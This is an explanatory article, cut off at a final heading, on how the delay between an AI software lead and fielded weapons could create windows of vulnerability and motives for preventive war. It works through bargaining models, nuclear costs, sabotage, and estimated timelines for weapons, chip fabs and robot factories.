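# The gap between a lead in AI software and fielded military power, and the risk of preventive attack

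## What is the gap between an AI lead and military power?

The gap between an AI lead and military power is the time between when a state gains clearly better AI than any of its rivals and when it fields the weapons and forces that this AI makes possible. The gap matters for international security because a rival that sees the lead during this time can still respond. It might bargain, steal the technology, or hurry to catch up. It might also attack, reasoning that it will not be able to later.

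A state or coalition has an *AI software lead* when its AI systems are clearly more capable than anyone else's, whatever weapons it has. The leader is the state or coalition with the lead, and the rival is the side that fears what the lead will become. *Fielded military power* consists of weapons, sensors and trained units that are in service and usable now. A torpedo design does not count, nor does a stored torpedo that no crew has learned to fire.

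Much of the gap comes from the *build-out*, the physical work of making chips, power supply, factories, weapons and sensors in quantity. Armed forces also need *adoption capacity*, the money and the ability to reorganise that let them use a new technology. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, and the interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. The paper also proposes a measure for part of the delay, "Compute Mobilization Latency", which is the time between a government's decision to turn the country's computing to national purposes and that capacity coming online. Some advantages may need no build-out because they work through existing computers, sensors and weapons. Cyberattack is the obvious candidate, and the gap could be very short on such a *software-only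 route*.

### Why software might run ahead of hardware

The gap could be significant because AI software may improve faster than factories do. This could happen in an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid growth in AI capability as AI systems speed up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a software feedback loop that would drive this growth. AI models find better algorithms, which produce better models, which then find still better algorithms, all without more chips.

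The loop might not sustain rapid growth. If the first generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, progress slows from the start. For rapid growth to last, each doubling of research effort must at least double performance, many times in a row. Estimates of past efficiency gains in software suggest that it often has, and on that basis MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would produce accelerating progress.

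An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production as AI and robots build more factories and more robots. This growth also feeds on itself, since machines that can extract materials, make parts and assemble robots can enlarge the industry that made them. People would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start before growth rates climb. They also expect research to speed up unevenly, fastest in mathematics and computer science and more slowly in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Weapons development is presumably among the slower fields, since few armies would rely on an untested missile in a war. If so, a leader could have far better software for some time before its arsenal changed. Judging how long would require production estimates, and the delay would be shorter if AI sped up testing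 and construction about as much as it speeds up programming.

### Three dates

A state's getting ahead in AI involves at least three separate moments. The first is when its systems become clearly better than its rivals'. The second is when rivals recognize the lead, which is probably later, though they might see it coming and be convinced beforehand. The third is when the lead becomes secure, meaning that a rival could no longer remove it by attacking without losses greater than the rival would accept. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that may be very late.

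These dates can be far apart. A leader may keep its best system to itself, and even a system it reveals may be hard to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. The first new weapon also doesn't make a country secure, since one battery of interceptors, however good, protects only one place.

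Take an invented case:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The leader's AI systems pull clearly ahead |
| 6 | The rival becomes convinced that the lead is real |
| 24 | New weapons begin to enter service |
| 48 | The lead is secure against attack |

The dates are illustrative. They are not a forecast, and the real intervals could be much shorter or much longer.

In this example the gap opens in month 0 and begins to close in month 24, when the first new weapons enter service. It has no exact end, because the weapons arrive a unit at a time, but by month 48 the leader has fielded enough to be safe. The rival knows about the lead and can still act on it from month 6 to month 48, a period of 42 months. The leader has no new weapons for the first 18 of those months and too few for the remaining 24.

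Moving a single date changes the rival's situation considerably. If the rival does not recognise the lead until month 30, it faces a leader that is already partly armed. If by month 8 the leader has scattered copies of its systems and hardened its data centres so well that no attack could undo the lead, the rival has two months to attack, even though the first new weapon is still sixteen months away. A rival that is convinced before month 0, perhaps from watching the data centres go up, may act before there is any lead to attack.

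### Windows, and two kinds of attack

Until month 48 the leader is in a *window of vulnerability*, a period in which an enemy would lose less by attacking it than by attacking later. The same period is a *window of opportunity* for the rival, but the rival can use it only once it knows the window exists. The rival's motive to attack comes from the vulnerability it expects to have itself after month 48.

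The phrase "window of vulnerability" comes from an American worry about missile silos. As *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts, US proponents of new missiles argued that the Soviet Union would be able to target American silos from the early 1980s, while the missiles meant to restore the balance would not be fielded until the middle or end of the decade. A country can also close such a window by making its missiles mobile instead of adding more. When later American missiles put Soviet and Chinese silos at risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, those countries moved a significant share of their own missiles onto mobile launchers.

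In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes from 2018, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera generalizes the idea of windows into the hypothesis that the risk of war rises as the relative power of states fluctuates more. The main concern is the declining state, meaning one that is losing power relative to another. The rival in the example could be in decline even while growing richer and better armed every year. Such a state may attack because it thinks war is likely anyway and would go better now than later. Or it may take more risks in diplomacy, because a war now seems less bad than a later one. It also hurries negotiations and discounts the other side's promises, because a state that will soon be much stronger cannot easily bind itself not to use its strength. Scholars call this difficulty the *commitment problem*, and it is central to the bargaining model of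 war.

Van Evera writes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and he quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death. His warning applies with some force to AI, because a rival that believes in month 6 that the leader will be unassailable by month 48 has a motive to attack even if the leader's programme is about to stall.

Such an attack is *preventive*, because the attacker strikes now in the expectation that it will be weaker later. In a *preemptive* attack, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. *Putin's Preventive War*, a study of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, lists Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as preventive, because Israel aimed to strike before Egypt could absorb a huge new supply of tanks and aircraft from the Eastern Bloc. Van Evera classes Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as preemptive.

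When striking first brings an advantage, both sides have a reason to attack and a reason to be nervous. In a window, only the declining side has a reason to attack. The leader in the example wants to be left alone until month 48. Even if it proved that it was not preparing an attack, the rival would still have a motive to strike, because it fears the leader's position in month 60 rather than an attack next week. Better warning systems help against preemption because they can ease the fear of an imminent attack, but they do little about the rival's motive here.

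Writers on AI do not always distinguish preemptive from preventive attack. Pruet and colleagues describe a lagging nation that must choose whether to "preemptively hobble" its adversary's AI, but the motive they give it, avoiding a worse position later, is a preventive one. The gap could indirectly lead to real preemption if the leading nation expects the lagging one to attack in month 10 and so strikes in month 9. Van Evera thinks such reciprocal fears almost never start wars, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as a threat to others and so seldom expect others to fear them.

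### What the rival is afraid of

A better drone fleet might win a regional war, but the most alarming scenarios involve a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether experts expect anyone to gain such an advantage. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain) will use it to speed up AI research, so that nobody can catch up, and weapons research. Eventually that actor can neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss to itself and stop every other AI programme by force. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without yielding a military technology that lets one actor prevail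 over all the others. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, and it no longer matters which state is ahead.

How a government would behave in month 6 depends partly on which doctrine it accepts. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine will see its last chance to save its independence, while one that accepts the replacement doctrine will see a competitor with better software, which is unwelcome but not clearly a reason for war.

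The main obstacle to a decisive advantage is a *secure second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. Submarines are the standard example because they are so hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which are to carry American nuclear missiles, goes on its first deployment, the science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's life. Such advances might eventually expose submarines, but only after someone had manufactured the sensors, spread them across an ocean and trained people to read them. That delay is an example of the gap between an AI lead and military power.

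### Why the question is live in late 2026

Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision) now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Their role is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence of an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most new technologies give researchers a one-off boost at best, and coding agents might do the same.

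In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI, wins. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both statements, do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Meanwhile, Pruet and colleagues find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research and development budget of nearly every country. A software lead could therefore appear inside a company before any defence ministry had ordered weapons to exploit it.

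No one has shown that AI, or anything AI might invent, can provide a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues call superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility" for now, and they suspect that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. None of the officials and experts who spoke to Pruet and colleagues expressed confidence that they could predict how AI will change international security. But a rival can fear such an advantage before anyone demonstrates it. Rendall and colleagues allow that a state might risk even nuclear war to keep another from gaining one, and they think this especially likely if the other side's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the invented timeline, the rival comes to believe roughly this about the other side's systems in month 6.

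## Why would a future shift in power cause an attack now?

In the invented timeline, the rival becomes convinced in month 6 that the leader will be safe from attack by month 48. This gives the rival good reason to be alarmed, but not obviously to attack, because a war would harm both sides and the leader, still poorly armed, would gain from offering concessions to avoid one. An explanation of preventive attack therefore has to show why the two governments can't reach an agreement.

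### War as a failed bargain

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war kills people and destroys things, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. This is true even when a government expects to profit from the war, since it would still suffer losses in the fighting. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two governments failed to find a deal that both preferred, and not just that war looked attractive to someone.

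Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute a stake (territory, say, or influence over their neighbours) that yields a benefit worth 1 in each period. Each state values a benefit next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so its *discount factor*, δ, is 0.9. Holding the whole stake forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 10. If the states fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole stake for good and suffers a one-off loss of 1 whether or not it wins. War is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each, or 8 in total from a stake worth 10. Any split that gives each state more than 0.4 of the stake in every period is better than war for both.

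Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments could miss such a deal. Each may have private information about its own strength and resolve, and gain by exaggerating them. They may also face a commitment problem, because one side would have a reason to break the deal later. Fearon also considers stakes that can't be divided, but thinks this explanation is weak, though logically sound. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but nothing would make the loser honour the result.

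### Why the leader's promise fails

Now let power shift. Call the rival's chance of winning a war today p, and suppose that it falls by d next period and stays there. Call the rival's cost of war c. If the rival attacks now, it can expect

p/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole stake this period, worth 1. Next period the leader is stronger, and it will offer only enough to keep the rival from fighting, which is whatever a war would then be worth to the rival. The leader may swear today to be more generous than that. But no court will enforce the promise, and the rival can see that the leader will have no reason to keep it. Waiting is therefore worth at most

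1 + δ[(p − d)/(1 − δ) − c].

The rival attacks when the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting terms, this happens when

δd/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + (1 − δ)c.

The left side is what the rival loses by being weaker from next period on. On the right, 1 − p is the most the leader can give the rival this period beyond what it would expect from fighting, and (1 − δ)c is what the rival saves by putting off the cost of a war. This inequality is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rearranged, and a special case of one that Powell uses.

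With δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, the right side is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the rival's chance of winning drops suddenly from 0.5 to 0.2, d is 0.3 and the left side is 0.27/0.1 = 2.7. The rival attacks because 2.7 is greater than 0.6. Comparing the payoffs gives the same answer, since attacking is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The rival would attack even if the leader offered as much as it could credibly promise. In Powell's general condition, that is everything beyond what the leader could secure by fighting, because no one would believe a larger promise. If war also reduces the leader's payoff by 1, fighting next period would be worth 8 − 1 = 7 to the leader, so it can credibly promise the rival the remaining 3. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the rival, which is still less than the 4 it would get by attacking. Powell shows that the same condition covers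 preemptive attack, because a state that keeps talking when it could strike first gives the other side the advantage of surprise, which is also a sudden shift in power.

Both sides correctly judge who is stronger and when that will change, and neither wants conquest for its own sake. The rival attacks, in Fearon's words, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Fearon adds that the rival has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not decline and it would have no need to attack now.

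AI may make the leader's promise harder to believe. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition have little to fear from such penalties. The post gives a personal estimate that a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain that advantage. The commitment problem doesn't depend on this estimate, because it can arise even if the rival's chance of winning falls by only 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2.

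The model assumes that each state acts as a single rational person. Powell shows that without this assumption, a faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in office. AI adds a further complication, because the lead may belong to a company whose plans the government doesn't control. Fearon himself doubts that the preventive motive often causes a war on its own. He concludes that Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 made Berlin much more willing to run risks, but that other causes were also needed to produce the war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

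### Sudden and gradual fielding

The example so far assumes that the whole fall of 0.3 happens between one period and the next. If it is spread evenly over five periods, d is 0.06 and the left side of the condition is 0.054/0.1 = 0.54, which is below 0.6, so the rival does not attack. The right side also grows as p falls, which makes the later steps safer than the first. If the fall is spread over only four periods, d is 0.075 and the left side is 0.675, so the rival attacks.

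The leader has to pay for this peace:

| Period | Rival's chance of winning | Value of attacking | Share of the stake that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| 6 onwards | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

While the leader is weak, it concedes nearly everything in dispute, and once it is strong, it takes nine-tenths permanently. The rival accepts because its large early share makes up for the small later one. It is hard to imagine a real government conceding 94 percent of what is in dispute. If the leader conceded only 0.6 of the stake in the first period, waiting would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.66 to the rival, less than attacking is worth, so the rival would attack. Gradual fielding makes a peaceful bargain possible here, but only if the leader is willing to concede enough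 early on.

Suppose the leader gains its AI software lead many periods before it fields anything. The rival's chance of winning stays at 0.5 throughout the gap and then drops by 0.3 all at once. In every period except the last, d is zero, so the rival loses nothing by waiting one more period. The condition holds only in the last period before fielding. Lengthening the gap from two periods to twenty therefore delays the attack but does not prevent it. Both sides even gain from the delay, because the war's damage comes later.

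In the invented timeline, this means the danger comes rather late. If a period is one year, and the weapons that arrive between months 24 and 48 cut the rival's chance of winning by 0.15 in each of two years, the left side is 1.35, well above 0.6, and the rival attacks in the year before month 24. It has no reason to attack in month 6, because the AI lead hasn't yet changed anyone's chance of winning a war.

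In the model, "fielding" means anything that lowers p, not just new weapons, and with AI this might happen well before the factories are finished. If the leader is about to put its systems beyond the reach of attack, the rival's prospects are about to fall abruptly, and in the model the rival attacks just before that happens. A software-only route could have the same effect in the first weeks of the lead.

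Only a rival that cares enough about the future would start this kind of war. A government that valued the next period only half as much as the current one would not attack in the sudden case, because most of what it stood to lose would lie in a future it cared little about.

### When the war would be nuclear

A cost of 1 is far too low for a war between nuclear powers, so let c be 6, again an invented number. Attacking now is then worth 5 − 6 = −1 to the rival. Submitting, which means letting the leader take the whole stake forever, is worth 0, so the rival prefers even submission to war.

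The inequality no longer applies in this case, because it assumes that the rival's payoff next period is its payoff from war, 2 − 6 = −4. A rival that can get 0 by giving way would do so. The inequality would give 2.7 against 1.1, which points to an attack, but only because of that assumption, so one has to compare the payoffs directly.

Fear of a bad peace is then no longer enough to make the rival attack, and it must expect something worse. Suppose the rival believes that the leader will destroy it once the new weapons are ready, and values this outcome at −10. Even if the leader hands over the whole stake this period, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 to the rival. Attacking is worth −1, so the rival attacks.

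The state may attack even if it isn't certain that waiting would lead to its destruction. If it puts the chance of destruction at one in four and otherwise expects to submit, waiting is worth 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so it still attacks. If it puts the chance at one in five, waiting is worth −0.8, so it waits.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a similar fear, that the United States would use an AI-enabled decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They note that an adversary may doubt whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it that way. If a rival gives each step even odds, it puts the chance of the worst outcome at one in eight. Waiting is then worth about −0.1, and the rival does not attack. An adversary might also expect the advantage to be temporary,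 which would make waiting better still. The rival's beliefs about the leader's intentions matter a great deal when war is this destructive, though they hardly mattered in the case of the less destructive war.

The model oversimplifies nuclear weapons in another way. It implies that if war is worth −1 to the rival, the leader could take the entire stake today, without AI, because the rival would never fight for it, but nuclear powers don't surrender everything to one another. One reason is that a state that would never start a nuclear war might well fight one if invaded, and a model with only one kind of war can't represent that difference.

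Powell also objects to treating the damage from war as a one-off loss. If states are patient enough, any such loss looks trivial beside an endless stream of benefits, so even a small sudden shift in power leads to war. He prefers to assume that war permanently destroys some fraction f of the stake. Very patient states then fight over a sudden fall d only if d(1 − f) is greater than f. With a fall of 0.3, they fight only if war destroys less than about 23 percent of the stake. A large nuclear exchange would destroy much more than that, but a strike on a few data centres might not if it didn't escalate.

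### Hidden arming and unknown dates

The model so far assumes that power shifts on its own and that everyone sees it coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) objects that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. In the paper's model, a rival that can see the investment perfectly doesn't have to attack, because the threat of preventive war deters the leader from investing. When the leader can arm unseen, it may be tempted to do so and finish before the rival can respond. The rival knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that the leader is arming.

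It's unclear which of these cases is closer to AI. According to the LessWrong post, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but have far more trouble finding out which algorithms it runs. So the software looks more like the hidden case, while the factories that would build the weapons look more like the visible one. Deterrence also depends on the leader being able to stop. A government would find it harder to halt an AI industry that private companies have built for commercial reasons than to cancel a missile, and if complying with the threat would do the leader too much harm, the threat won't deter it.

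In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) drop the assumption that everyone knows when power will shift. In their model, a new military technology has some probability of arriving in each period, and governments act on the shift they expect. They can therefore attack to stop a weapon that would never have arrived, or do nothing just before one does. Bas and Coe attribute American inaction before the first Soviet bomb partly to a belief that the bomb was still a long way off.

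Suppose the fall of 0.3 in the first example, where c = 1, now arrives with probability λ in each period. The expected loss from waiting is 2.7λ and the threshold is still 0.6, so the rival attacks if λ is above about 0.22.

A rival can wait until the last moment to attack only if it knows when the weapons will be fielded. If it doesn't know, it attacks once it puts the chance of fielding above 22 percent per period. A rival that puts the chance at 30 percent attacks as soon as it forms that estimate, which might be in month 6. A rival that puts it at 10 percent waits until it changes its estimate or the weapons appear. If the estimate rises as the factories are built, the attack comes somewhere in the middle of the gap.

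Bas and Coe also find that war can break out before either side has the technology. This is more likely when one side has the better chance of getting it, or when both expect a war once either side gets it. In the invented timeline, such a war would start before month 0.

Bas and Coe's basic model allows for only one new technology and holds the probability of its arrival constant. They also consider a version in which that probability grows over time, and their later article *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) returns to the problem for nuclear programmes. The assumption of a single technology suits AI poorly, because an AI lead would presumably produce a succession of weapons, and the early ones might speed up the later ones. Bas and Coe also assume that no arms control agreement could be enforced, because neither side can monitor the other well enough.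 That may be true of AI, but it is disputed.

Uncertainty could also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that standard models predict too much war because they leave out this uncertainty, though commitment problems still cause some wars. Past and present capabilities would be a poor guide to a shift caused by AI, since a software lead might not affect military capabilities until the first weapons entered service. A rival that relied on them would underestimate the shift and not attack during the gap, though it might later regret waiting.

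### Slowing the leader down

A rival could also try to delay the build-out by sabotage or small strikes. Peter Schram has studied such limited force, which slows a rising state without a full war. Bas and Coe leave it out of their model for simplicity. They say it would probably be less destructive than war but might need repeating, and that a state would choose whichever was more cost-effective.

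Suppose that sabotage keeps the rival's chance of winning at 0.5 and its share of the stake at half, but that the rival loses k in each period by using it. Sabotage is then worth (0.5 − k)/0.1, or 5 − 10k. With c = 1, it beats war as long as k is below 0.1. With c = 6, the rival won't go to war, and its alternative to sabotage is a peace worth at most 1 (the whole stake now and nothing afterwards). Sabotage is then worthwhile for any k up to 0.4. So the prospect of nuclear war could make a rival readier to use limited force, but only if the leader doesn't respond with nuclear war.

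Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding AI-designed "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse.

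Instead of slowing the leader, the rival might try to keep up by building its own forces. By the same calculation, a war that costs 1 is cheaper if keeping up costs more than 0.1 per period. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war that requires no shift in power. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". Eisenhower was considering an attack by the stronger side, so a leader in AI could make the same calculation.

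For AI, the least realistic assumption in these models may be that the winner of a war keeps the stake forever. If a rival bombed the leader's data centres, most of the researchers would survive, along with copies of the software, and the leader would rebuild. Suppose the attack costs the rival 1 and only postpones the sudden fall of 0.3, and the rival receives half the stake each period until the fall. A delay of two periods makes the attack worth about 1.1, less than the 1.9 that the leader can offer for peace. Attacking becomes the better choice only when the delay reaches six periods. If a period is a year, the rival would need to be confident of setting the leader back by six years.

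## How long would the physical build-out take?

In the invented timeline, the leader's first new weapons enter service 24 months after it pulls ahead in AI. That would be very fast by current standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. According to its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 major programmes that have delivered a usable weapon took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from their formal start. Another 17 that have yet to deliver are expected to take 149 months on average.

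A leader with much better AI could move faster than the Pentagon usually does, but it would still have to design its weapons, obtain chips and materials, equip factories, test prototypes and produce the weapons in quantity. AI would speed up some of these steps much more than others, and the slow ones would largely determine how long the gap lasts.

### From programme start to first delivery

GAO stops counting at *initial operational capability*, when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Training and reorganising the rest of the force takes longer. Even for the period GAO counts, the averages are probably too low, because they leave out six programmes, most of them long delayed, that do not yet have new delivery dates.

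The reasons programmes gave GAO for their delays include immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. Better AI would presumably help most with the software. The Pentagon spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for its GPS satellites before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. AI coding agents might have shortened that work considerably and still not rescued the programme. GAO found in 2019 that the programme was neglecting user feedback and that unsolved problems were piling up as a result.

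Programmes that start with proven technology go faster. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, reached full-rate production within five years. It used a fast-track Pentagon process designed to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this process between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and several have ended without producing anything troops could use. A leader that wants to move quickly would therefore do better to put its AI into existing missiles and aircraft than to invent new ones. According to GAO, the Pentagon said in its November 2025 reform strategy that it has no fully funded process for turning commercial products into a working chain of sensors and weapons within 24 months. So month 24 in the invented timeline is roughly the Pentagon's goal for off-the-shelf products.

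These figures are for the most expensive weapons, built in peacetime. Small drones take much less time to build than submarines. A government that expected an attack would also accept more risk and pay more for speed, as the United States did in its shipyards before 1941.

Physical testing is harder to speed up. Technical problems in flight tests delayed delivery of Dark Eagle, the US Army's ground-launched hypersonic missile, by more than two years. According to DefenseScoop, the Army and the Navy had to pause manufacturing until the missile had flown successfully. Better AI might have found the faults sooner, or caught them in simulation before anyone built a missile. But a simulation of hypersonic flight is only as accurate as the flight data it is built on, and running more tests at once doesn't help much when a fix depends on the results of the last test.

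Suppose, for illustration, that the 132 months consist of 48 months of design and programming, 36 of testing, and 48 of tooling and first production. If AI makes design and programming ten times faster, the total falls to about 89 months, a third less. Even if they took no time, the other steps would take 84 months. With the tenfold speedup, the leader would also have to cut the time for those other steps roughly in half to deliver in 48 months, and by more than three-quarters to deliver in 24.

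### Chip plants

If the leader needs more advanced chips than existing plants can supply, it will have to build new chip factories, or *fabs*. In April 2026 remarks quoted by SemiWiki, C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that developing a new chip technology and bringing it to volume production takes five to seven years.

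Wei made the April remark while discussing Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk is planning, so he had some reason to stress how hard the business is. But TSMC's experience in Arizona supports him. The company announced its first fab there in 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In Taiwan it usually needs about two years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes the difference to labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers.

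Fabs are hard to build quickly partly because they need so much fitting out. A large fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections, according to Semiconductor Digest. It also reports estimates from the fab builder Exyte that going from design and permits to first production takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20.

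Experience speeds up construction. TSMC has cut its building time outside Taiwan from about six quarters to four or five, according to the German technology site Hartware (*TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant*, 2026). The company now expects its second Arizona fab to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026), about a year earlier than it once planned. One TSMC executive said that the company had learned which local contractors it could work with. An AI system could perhaps speed up this learning, though some of it seems to require having worked with the contractors.

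The supply of chipmaking machines is another constraint. Toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials have backlogs worth billions of dollars, and they would have to enlarge their own factories before they could deliver much faster. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it prepares capacity with its suppliers well in advance. A leader that suddenly wanted twice as many fabs would not have given its suppliers that notice.

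None of this has to delay the first new weapons. Many weapons use older kinds of chip, and TSMC says demand for most of these is not strong, so there may be room for military orders. A government could also divert advanced chips from other uses, such as smartphones, which brought in 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company is already converting machines from one generation of chip to the next. Chip plants would probably matter more in the later years of a build-out, when the leader wanted far more computing power than existing plants could supply.

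### When robots build the factories

So far this section has considered factories that people build and run. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how fast production could grow once AI and robots do the work. They call their paper "a rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify this.

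They expect physical growth to start later than the growth in AI capability, because mental work is easier to automate. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy does. It also produces plenty of documents and other data to learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. And because AI research happens entirely on computers, it avoids many of the obstacles of the physical world.

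They also expect physical growth to be slower at first. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while they guess that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies, but a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make a million of them. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

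The growth would come in three stages:

1. *AI-directed human labour.* People still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch what they did and advise them as they worked. AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects.
2. *Fully autonomous robot factories.* Robots and other machines replace human workers, until together they can do every job in the economy, including making more robots. No single robot has to be able to copy itself. The factories as a group do the copying.
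3. *Nanotechnology.* Very small machines build things atom by atom. Small objects are quicker to make than large ones, so production could eventually double in days or weeks.

The first stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could come quite soon after the AI lead. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They multiply three rough gains to get this figure. Good instructions could make the average worker about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management could triple the output of the average firm, since the top firms are about three times as productive. And the manual workforce might double as AI took over office jobs and people moved to factories and building sites. The product is 12, which they round to ten.

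A tenfold increase looks high for the industries that matter most. Top firms partly owe their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply. A chip plant that already runs day and night with expert staff has less to gain than a badly managed workshop. A missile plant that goes from 500 to 5,000 missiles a year needs ten times as much propellant and ten times as many guidance units, so each supplier has to expand by a similar amount. But even a threefold rise in output would make a large military difference, and it might come years before any robot factory.

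### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the second stage by how long it takes the number of robots to double. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Using two methods, they estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, the first doubling by self-copying factories would take about one year.

One way to estimate the build-out time is to ask how fast existing factories could reproduce themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If all of that value had been new buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This calculation leaves out human labour, which accounts for roughly half the cost of new equipment, but automated factories could run at night, and Davidson and Hadshar think that this more than makes up for it. Much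 better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other way is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. That is too optimistic, because at this pace companies would run out of existing factories and have to build new ones in weeks, at enormous cost. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing human engineers with cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

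Both methods assume that robots can already do any physical job as well as a person. Both also use averages across manufacturing, which could hide a slow industry, such as chipmaking, that delays the rest. The paper isn't quite consistent, giving "the order of a year" in the main text but concluding in an appendix that the first doublings would take a few years. As a check, Davidson and Hadshar note that stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, with human workers and ordinary management. A first doubling in one to three years seems a fair estimate.

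### A thousandfold increase

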